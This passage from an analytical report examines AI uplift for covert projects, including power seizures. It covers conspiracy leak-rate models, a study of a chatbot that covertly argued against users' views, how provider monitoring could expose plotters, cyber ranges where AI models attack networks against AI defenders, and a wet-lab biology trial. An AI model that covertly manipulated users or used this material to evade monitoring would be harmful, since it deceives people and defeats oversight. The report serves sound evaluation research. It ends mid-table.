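The paper's mathematics also has a flaw. A reader of the journal, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when the number of conspirators falls over time, the paper's chance of past exposure rises and then declines, as if an exposed conspiracy could become secret again. The handling editor agreed, but replied that the main results still hold because they use a constant number of people. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, corrects the flaw by adding up the risk over time.

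The later paper's formula still never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people are involved, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. Because of this cap, a hoax with 411,000 participants takes 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, and one with 714,000 takes 3.2. The cap makes hardly any difference for groups of a hundred or fewer at leak rates like those in the table.

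The argument about small teams depends heavily on the leak rate p. The illustrative 0.5% a month in the headcount calculation comes to about 6% a year, roughly 240 times Grimes's highest estimate. At Grimes's rate, a group of 100 would have only a 2.4% chance of being exposed within a year, against 0.1% for a group of five, so being small would help very little. But that estimate, which comes from the FBI case, counts 500 laboratory staff, and Grimes notes that only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 instead raises the leak rate to about 0.44% a year, and the chance of exposure to 35% for the group of 100 and 2% for the group of five. The secrecy advantage of a small team is therefore negligible or large depending on which people one counts.

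The model has two other limits when applied to a seizure of power. It covers only leaks from inside, so the work of police and informers would add to the risk of exposure. It also treats exposure as failure, whereas Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their purpose. A plot to seize a government has to stay hidden until the seizure starts, which may be months instead of decades.

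### An AI that had to hide its purpose

One experiment has directly compared an AI system working covertly with one working openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without announcing that it was doing so. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

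The 20-point gap can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because the two chatbots differed in more than openness. The covert one had to wait for its subject to arise naturally, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. Another 2026 experiment, *Just the Facts*, helps to separate these explanations. In it, an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, the effect was about 1.8 points weaker, which was not distinguishable from no change (the interval runs from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 stronger). Halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference either. Only removing its factual evidence clearly weakened the effect.

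So neither the announcement nor the number of words seems to matter much. The more likely explanation is that the covert chatbot rarely got the chance to lay out its case. This is tentative, because views on economic policy may not respond to argument in the same way as conspiracy beliefs. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how AI beats expert human persuaders in studies but has left no visible mark on real campaigns. Having little chance to make an argument would also help explain that difference, because study participants have agreed to sit through one.

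The finding applies only partly to other covert work. In persuasion, the AI hides its purpose from the same person it has to influence, so hiding limits the contact through which it works. A team planning in private hides from the police, whose cooperation it doesn't need to make a good plan. I expect secrecy to hinder such a team less than it hindered the chatbot, at least while the team is doing desk work. The result is more relevant to recruitment, bribery and propaganda, where a covert group must influence people without revealing what it wants.

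The experiment also doesn't measure uplift, because no group had human persuaders. Human persuaders who had to wait for the right subject might have done just as badly as the chatbot. Velez and colleagues show that secrecy can remove most of an AI system's effect, which is a good reason to test for it, but they don't show whether secrecy also shrinks the AI's advantage over people.

### Fewer confidants, and a new witness

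AI could make secrecy easier because a group that uses it needs fewer people who might talk, as assumed in the headcount calculation. In Shapiro's terms, an AI model also would not skim the funds, so the leader needs fewer of the audits that leave a trail. This depends on the model following instructions and reporting its work accurately. If its user has to check everything, the group still needs some supervision, although checking a model's output involves fewer people than checking a middleman's accounts.

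In each of Grimes's three cases, someone inside the institution who had not been part of the conspiracy exposed the programme. These people were Snowden, the health official Peter Buxtun and the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst. Hagen takes this point from the philosopher M Dentith and refines it. An organization that replaced staff with AI would lose such bystanders as well as potential conspirators, which suggests that counting only the people a plot needs understates how much AI could help to keep it secret.

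But using a hosted model can also expose a team, because providers monitor how customers use their systems. In 2025, Anthropic detected and disrupted an espionage campaign that had used its Claude model to do most of the work. The provider's staff could also expose a project, as a bystander exposed PRISM. A team can avoid this by running a model privately, but such models trail the best hosted ones by some months. An experiment that gives participants the newest hosted model and doesn't review their prompts therefore offers a combination of ability and privacy that outsiders can't ordinarily get.

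A rough calculation shows how much monitoring by an AI provider would cancel the benefit. Suppose five people with AI can replace a hundred without it. At Grimes's highest leak rate, removing 95 people cuts the monthly risk of exposure by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the group would be more exposed than before if the provider had more than a 0.2% chance of noticing the plot each month. That threshold rises to 3.4% at the leak rate based on the 28 hair analysts, and to 38% at the illustrative rate of 0.5% per person per month. No public figure exists for a provider's chance of noticing a plot, and it surely varies with what the group asks for, since writing intrusion software may look more suspicious than drafting a speech.

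The usual uplift comparison, between five people with AI and the same five without it, is less favourable to AI. The group stays the same size, so AI adds a way for the secret to get out without reducing the existing risk, unless it shortens the work or replaces outside advisers. Secrecy could therefore reduce uplift in an ordinary experiment even if AI made large conspiracies unnecessary.

I think whether AI makes secrecy easier depends mainly on who controls the model. Outsiders who rent access can confide in fewer people, but the provider may monitor their use. That added risk of exposure could easily outweigh the benefit of having fewer confidants, and the evidence doesn't settle the question. People who run an AI company, or a government with its own systems, control the monitoring themselves, so they can have fewer confidants without adding an independent witness. Davidson and colleagues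 worry most about this situation. Researchers who test secrecy should state which situation their test represents.

### Putting secrecy into an experiment

Researchers can add secrecy to an ordinary uplift experiment with a harmless task, such as planning a surprise product launch that a rival team tries to discover. They would randomize both secrecy and AI access, which gives the four scores needed for the calculation at the start of this section. It's better to vary the components of secrecy separately, since each may change uplift differently.

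Limits on consultation are the simplest secrecy constraint to add to an experiment. A covert team would lose the kind of expert help that was on hand at Los Alamos, and the loss would probably hurt teams without AI more, because the others could still ask the model. In that case secrecy would increase uplift. Researchers could allow outside questions but make them risky, for example by giving the opposing team a one-in-twenty chance of seeing each one. Real groups constantly weigh advice against the risk of exposure. Comparing how many questions teams ask with and without AI would show how much advice the model replaces.

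The channels that observers watch should include the AI itself. One group of teams could use the best hosted model while observers read a random sample of the prompts. Another could use an older model that nobody watches, and a third could have no AI. Comparing the three would show whether the model's ability or its privacy matters more, and would measure how much teams lose by using a model some months behind the best. Participants need to know how much the observers can see, and they need to be assured that the researchers' own recordings don't count as detection, or they will hide from the researchers too.

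The observers also need to watch innocent teams doing similar work with nothing to conceal. Suppose they flag 90% of covert teams and 5% of innocent ones. If half of the teams are covert, 18 of every 19 flags are correct. If only one team in a thousand is covert, about one flag in 56 is correct, and a provider that acted on every flag would mostly be acting against ordinary customers. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately, so that an analyst can work out what share of flags would be correct where plots are rare.

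The experiment also needs a penalty for being noticed. Without one, teams will ignore secrecy, and it will appear not to affect their performance. Experimenters could end the task and withhold the team's bonus, and randomly vary the size of the bonus to test whether performance falls as the stakes rise. No ethical experiment can come near the stakes of a real conspiracy, so the results will probably understate how much secrecy hampers a team. Some older exercises avoided this problem by measuring detection instead. For example, the US government's Project BACCHUS tested whether a small covert facility would attract attention.

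A penalty on the whole team leaves out betrayal, which is what the headcount argument is about. Researchers could get everyone's consent to a game that includes informers, then privately offer each member a reward for informing the opposing team. The share who accept would give a leak rate under known conditions for groups of known size, which Grimes's three scandals could not provide. The rate alone would mean little, since betraying strangers for a bonus is easy. How it changes with group size, or when an AI system replaces some members, would be more informative.

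## What active defenders do to measured AI performance

In most tests of AI, nobody is looking for the attacker, so hiding doesn't matter. Cybersecurity researchers have done the most to change this, because they can run the same attack on a cyber range with and without an active defender, a person or AI agent who watches the network and responds to intrusions. In these tests, defenders sometimes stop an AI attacker completely and sometimes make no difference, but the tests don't show how defenders affect uplift.

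### Ranges without a defending team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

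When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, these results are compatible with true success rates of 26% to 88% for the newer version and 7% to 65% for the earlier one, so they don't show on their own that the newer version is better. Better evidence is that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

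The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. If each step carried the invented 3% risk of detection from the earlier calculation, the model's 30% success rate would fall to about 11%.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but left none in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth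 run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security staff watched the network or responded. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started inside the network. The 100% success rate therefore applies to attackers who are already inside. If only a quarter of attackers got into the network, a quarter would succeed overall.

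AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. Outsiders would have to deal with those safeguards, though people who control a model might not. The models had no internet access, which may have made the test harder. The restriction was a sensible precaution, since several developers' models reached real systems during security evaluations that year, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

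If two models always solve a cyber range, it can compare them only by speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. On an unwatched network, being slow costs only money. But if a security team had a constant 2% chance each hour of finding and expelling the intruder, GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about 73% of the time and GPT-6 Astra about 42%. The defenders would lower both success rates but raise the newer model's uplift over the older one from zero to 31 percentage points.

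This calculation assumes that the risk of detection grows with time. If defenders instead notice individual actions, and the newer model takes just as many actions in fewer hours, its advantage disappears. Counting the alerts each run set off would help show which assumption is more accurate.

### Ranges with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organization's own computers. Defenders had administrator access and could block connections, stop programs or isolate machines.

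On two simpler networks, the attacker had an hour to capture hidden items called flags. On two professional training networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military intelligence scenario, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, and the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over completely.

| Network | Defender | Result without a defender | Result with a defender |
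|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags |
| 6 machines | One agent on every machine, or one managing them all | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent guarding one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent on every machine, or one managing them all | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags |
| Enterprise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
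| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in 4 h 11 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 6 h 53 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 h | 0 machines in 4 h 39 min |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarize these results as attacker success of 41–100% without defenders and 0–55% with them. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes the same finding as a reduction "by 0–55%", which is a different claim. The 55% appears to come from the enterprise network, where attackers took 11 machines without a defender and 6 with one. If so, 55% of the attackers' success remained and the reduction was 45%. On three of the four networks, the best defence reduced success by 100%.

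Even as a measure of what remained, the 0–55% range omits the weaker defences. The attacker still captured 67% of the flags on the six-machine network when one agent guarded a single machine. On the enterprise network, it took 85% of the machines against alias2-mini, the same share as with no defender. The 41% figure is also a poor baseline because it combines eight networks, and the researchers added defenders to only two of them. Analysts should use the rows of the table instead of either range.

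The scoring also overstates how well some of the defenders did. It credits an agent guarding one database machine on the 30-machine network with preventing the capture of 33% of the flags. But the attacker also missed 10 of the 30 flags when there was no defender, so the agent did not reduce the number captured.

Each defended setting on the professional networks had a single run, which makes the results there hard to interpret. On the enterprise network, the attacker took 11 machines in one of its two undefended sessions and 6 in the other, when some machines crashed. It also took 6 against the Claude defender. The defender more clearly slowed the attack, which took almost three times as long. The attacker still won, partly because the defender had not secured its own monitoring system.

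On the military network, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several undefended sessions to take 16 machines. The defended runs lasted under seven hours, and the researchers ended them once the attacker stopped making progress. In its first undefended session, the attacker took three machines in just over four hours, so the fair comparison is between about three machines without defenders and none with them.

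The defender doesn't fully explain that difference either. In the run with alias2-mini, the defender put its blocking rules on the wrong machine, and the researchers attribute the outcome mainly to strong passwords and other existing protections. Those protections were also in place when the attacker compromised 16 machines, so chance and the shorter time are both plausible explanations.

On the two simpler networks, the outcome depended on who was faster. The defenders secured the machines in 3 to 15 minutes, while an attacker facing no defenders took 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag. A faster attacker might have got in before the defences were up. Opus 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the zeros in the table may not hold for current attackers, though current models would presumably also defend faster.

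Defenders on the 30-machine network also blocked connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The score counted only flags, so they lost no points for shutting down the network. A company that did this would halt its own business, and a government that did it during an attempted coup might cause the disruption the plotters wanted. A realistic test would need to score defenders on keeping services running as well as on keeping intruders out.

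In the later paper, Balassone and colleagues ran 20 experiments on an enterprise and a military network, all with an active AI defender. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. All 10 attacks on the enterprise network succeeded, and all 10 on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The results followed this pattern regardless of the defender model or the group imitated.

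The later experiments give firmer evidence than the single runs, but they have no undefended condition, so they can't show how much the defenders affected the results. They also cover only two networks, too few to show which features of a network decide the outcome. The microcredit trials had the same limitation.

Many of the researchers behind both papers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and some work for the company that supplied the professional networks. This commercial interest is a reason to rely more on their tables than on their summaries. For example, Alias Robotics claims total prevention "in multiple military-grade configurations" in a promotional post, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, although the paper has only one military network, which two models each defended once. However, the researchers do report in detail how alias2-mini failed on the enterprise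 network, where it detected the attacker after about 20 minutes but later locked itself out of its own machine.

### How realistic the defenders are

In some ways, an AI defender on a range has an easier job than a security team. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, concerned real attacks. On the military range, the attacker's activity set off 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes. Tests without ordinary users, such as Zero Energy, spare defenders the work of separating attacks from normal activity, so they probably make defenders look more effective than they would be at a large organization.

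Prinos and Brush also show that automated protection can behave like an active defender. Their experiments used an automated attacker made by their employer, Horizon3.ai, against an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product that detects and responds to intrusions automatically. In early trials, alerts left over from one test made the product more likely to treat activity in the next as an attack. It then disabled accounts and isolated machines so quickly that several consecutive tests produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush solved this by clearing the alerts and resetting the machines after every test.

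Resetting the test between runs makes the runs comparable, but it also removes the defenders' memory of earlier attempts. The test therefore measures the chance of success on a first attempt, against defenders who have no reason to be suspicious. In a year-long operation, the team would have to make many attempts against defenders who remember the failures, so the measured rate would be too high for every attempt after the first.

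The product's behaviour also changed during the experiments. If researchers tested teams with AI in one month and teams without it in the next, the change in the defence could account for part of the measured uplift. The presence of commercial protection also doesn't indicate how strong it is. Prinos and Brush cite an assessment of 11 such products in which most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. A test description should therefore include how the protection performed, for example the share of attacks it stopped before the experiment began.

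### Lower success and lower uplift

All of these studies measure how well AI systems attack on their own. Measuring uplift requires comparing human teams that use AI with teams that don't, and none of the studies does this. A fall in an AI attacker's success when defenders are active therefore doesn't show that uplift falls.

In a hypothetical experiment, 80% of teams with AI succeed against an undefended network and 40% against a defended one. The change in uplift depends on how often teams without AI succeed against each network.

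| Teams without AI | Their success, undefended | Their success, defended | Uplift, undefended | Uplift, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose half of their successes | 50% | 25% | 30 points | 15 points |
| Lose nearly all of their successes | 50% | 5% | 30 points | 35 points |
| Fail either way | 0% | 0% | 80 points | 40 points |

Defenders halve the success of AI-assisted teams in all three rows, but uplift falls in two and rises in the third. Uplift could rise in practice if people with AI quickly find an alternative when defenders lock them out, while people without AI recover too slowly. A test that pits AI against AI can't show whether this happens, because it depends on how people respond.

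The last row describes novices, for whom the existing tests are most informative. If a novice could never break into the network without AI, their uplift is simply their success rate with it, and any drop in that rate is an equal drop in uplift. If the AI does all the work, its success rate when working alone is a fair estimate of that uplift. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave the agent no tactical advice. They started each session with one message and occasionally told the agent to continue, which a novice could do. But experts had already set up the software and the connections, and novices might fail at that stage.

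A success rate near zero under opposition also limits how much AI could help skilled teams, because uplift in percentage points can't exceed the success rate with AI. If defenders hold a network in all 10 runs, as on the military network, the attacker's true success rate is unlikely to be above 26% (the one-sided 95% limit). Uplift from a similar AI is therefore unlikely to exceed about 26 points on that network in a session of the same length, assuming that people working with the AI do no better than the AI alone, which nobody has tested there. A single successful defence, like those in the first paper, sets almost no limit, since it is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%.

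Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a test on a live university network of 8,000 machines, in which a system of AI agents called ARTEMIS outperformed 9 of 10 human participants at finding weaknesses. The test compared AI agents against people, rather than people who have AI against people who don't. The nine would presumably have done better if they could have handed the work to the agents, while the tenth might have done worse by relying on them. Uplift depends partly on how well people judge when to rely on AI, which this test didn't measure.

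Some of the same researchers had earlier run contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. They found no statistically significant difference between the agents' performance in attack and in defence. The contests had opponents but no human teams, and nobody can repeat them in the same form because the company that hosted the platform has discontinued it. The university test did have people, but none of these studies combines an active opponent with teams of people randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

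Some press coverage of Zero Energy made its own human comparison, setting the five months AISI spent building the test against the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run. Thesis9 points out that this compares making a test with passing it. AISI's estimate that people would take 20 hours to complete The Last Ones is closer to a control group, but it covers only how long the work takes, not what share of human teams would finish or how many would if someone were trying to stop them.

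### AI help for defenders

An attacking team's uplift also depends on what AI its opponents have. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Software makers had issued security fixes at record rates over the preceding months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

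Defenders can gain from AI. In a two-week exercise, staff at AISI used several models to look for faults in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. The staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Nobody had found that fault before, which suggests that the models helped the staff do more than they could have unaided. Measuring how much the models helped would require a control group.

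Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will remain challenging as models improve, because attackers and defenders gain equally. Their own results only partly support this, because using the same model on both sides did not make the contests even. With Opus 4.6 attacking and defending, the attacker won on the enterprise network and the defender won on the military one. Defence was cheap when it worked, and on the 30-machine network a single agent managing every machine stopped all captures for $1.31 in model usage. But this agent had administrator access to everything, and real organizations may hesitate to give an AI system that much power.

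On the enterprise network, the same attacker took 6 machines when the defenders used Opus 4.6 and 11 when they used alias2-mini. Each matchup was run only once, so chance could explain some of that gap. An attacking team that does well with AI against defenders without it may do much worse against defenders who have it, and a team without AI may do worse still. Researchers who test uplift under opposition should therefore report which model the defenders used, what access it had and how long it had to prepare.

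## Physical supplies, hands-on skill and changing conditions

Cyber ranges consist entirely of software, so participants don't have to wait for deliveries or learn manual skills. Operations outside a computer network usually include physical work, and they last far longer than a test. The best evidence on AI and hands-on work comes from a biology trial in the summer of 2025, which found no significant uplift for novices. But mistakes by the AI models of that time explain part of the result, and the trial lasted eight weeks, while a target operation might take a year.

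### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

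Participants worked alone, with objectives but no instructions. The laboratory supplied all the equipment and materials, but participants had to work out which ones they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The scorers did not know which group had produced a sample.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
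|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main measure, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks, which five people without AI and four with it achieved. The trial therefore found no uplift, but it could not rule out a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates (with AI to without) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

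The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

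Ability probably mattered as well as luck. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could start producing the virus. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at those two tasks, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The same few people tended to succeed at all the tasks, and they were assigned to groups at random.

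Results on individual steps were more favourable to AI. The largest gap was in growing cells, where the AI group's success rate was 14 percentage points higher, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. After seeing the data, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools all the tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

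### What benchmarks and forecasters had suggested

Computer-based tests had suggested a much bigger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, later found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on some of them. Answering a question correctly is only part of a laboratory task, and participants in the Active Site trial also had to do the work by hand.

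Forecasters also expected more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's main result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
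| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate predictions of how well novices would do, possibly because experts forget how hard a technique was to learn. With only 17 virologists, though, the ranking is noisy. The error matters for estimates of uplift that rely on specialists, because the virologists misjudged the control group as well as the effect of AI.

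Three months later, 65 of the forecasters returned, learned the result and re-estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change is probably about right, since the trial did not rule out a twofold uplift.

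### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested a natural reading of the trial, that AI can supply knowledge but not skill. They looked at the DNA task, the one core task where the AI group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 finished the task, so most of them seemed to have failed at the bench.

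Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, only some of which were the right ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56. The researchers also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes.

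By a rough calculation, this could have turned the AI group's two-point deficit into an uplift of about 14 points. Sixty of the group's 77 people got as far as requesting materials. If good advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 people would have finished. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is close to a best case for AI, because people who choose the right materials are probably also better at the bench. Only repeating the trial with current models would show how much of this gain they deliver.

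### Reasons the trial may understate or overstate uplift

Luca Righetti, one of the organizers, gives some reasons for caution in a post for METR. A trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it, and many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of a failing experiment. Other developers can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

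Hong and colleagues found that people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and neither were people who used AI more heavily. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither comparison was randomized and people in trouble may well ask for more help, which would hide a benefit. Randomly assigning some participants to longer training would test this properly.

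Low motivation may also have limited participants' performance. They earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and were far less committed than someone risking prison to carry out a plan. More determined people would probably do better with or without AI, so the effect on uplift is unclear.

Other features of the trial may have made AI look more useful than it is. Participants had the best models from three companies with no refusals to work around, which an ordinary member of the public would not have. They did not have to set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. These omissions make success easier in both groups, but they exaggerate uplift only if AI helps less with the missing work than with the tasks in the trial. That is plausible for waiting on deliveries (the unaccelerated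 days in the bottleneck formula) and less so for planning a project.

Participants couldn't email anyone or post questions on forums. In an open project, people without AI would ask a colleague, so this ban handicaps the control group and inflates the measured uplift. A covert team could not ask freely either, so the ban is fairly realistic for covert projects, even though the researchers imposed it for other reasons.

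### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. The standard case study is *The TEA Set* (1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. But everyone who worked only from published articles failed, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. One wire had to be short, and nobody had written this down because nobody had understood that it mattered. Visitors to a working laboratory copied a frame that happened to keep the wire short, while people with only a circuit diagram put a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire too long.

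In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argues that a protocol written by an AI has the same limits as any other written protocol. One Soviet plant took five years to produce a weapon, even though the institute that designed it had supplied full instructions and samples. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to local conditions then took years of testing. Novices also can't tell when the AI's advice is wrong.

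Vogel argues in *AI and bio-threat assessments* that AI tools for assessing weapons programmes miss tacit knowledge, which mattered in past programmes, because they work with information that people can quantify or write down. Benchmarks made of written questions also miss it.

The opposing view comes from Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, whose 2025 paper is the subject of *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). They argue that so-called tacit knowledge breaks down into separate abilities, many of which an AI can put into words. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training and taught himself to make a bomb from online sources. We can learn little from one success about how many others tried and failed. Breivik also managed without AI, and if determined people can learn from the internet, the control group succeeds more often and AI has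 less to add.

The trial's results don't clearly support either side. The researchers expected novices to struggle with growing cells because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that video can teach some skills that text can't. Participants did badly on the DNA task, but that task depended partly on a choice they could make at a desk. A lack of hands-on skill therefore explains less of the weak result than it first seemed to.

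However, the trial did not test what Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge, which a team builds up together and no single member holds, because everyone in it worked alone. It also did not include experienced people, who might gain more from AI because they could spot bad advice, or less if they already knew the answers.

General knowledge can also fail when applied to specific equipment. In early work at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on devices that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that switching to o1 seemed to fix this, although users then complained that its long answers slowed them down. The gap between a general procedure and a particular lab's equipment can therefore close quickly when the model changes.

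The gap in judgement about what to try next seems to be closing more slowly. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the scoring criteria. Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. The benchmark comes from a company that works in this area, and it scores agents against what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only good choice. A comparison with human experts on the same records would make the 40.8% easier to interpret. Still, a novice with no one to supply the hint would struggle to choose the next experiment.

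Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026).

### Robots as substitutes for hands

If AI can't teach people a physical skill, it might still direct a robot to do the task. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general language models could control a simulated humanoid across ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

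The usefulness of such rates depends on how many actions a job needs and whether the robot can try again. Suppose the figures above apply to single actions and each action succeeds independently.

| Success per action | Actions in the job | Whole job, no second tries | Whole job, one retry per action |
|---|---|---|---|
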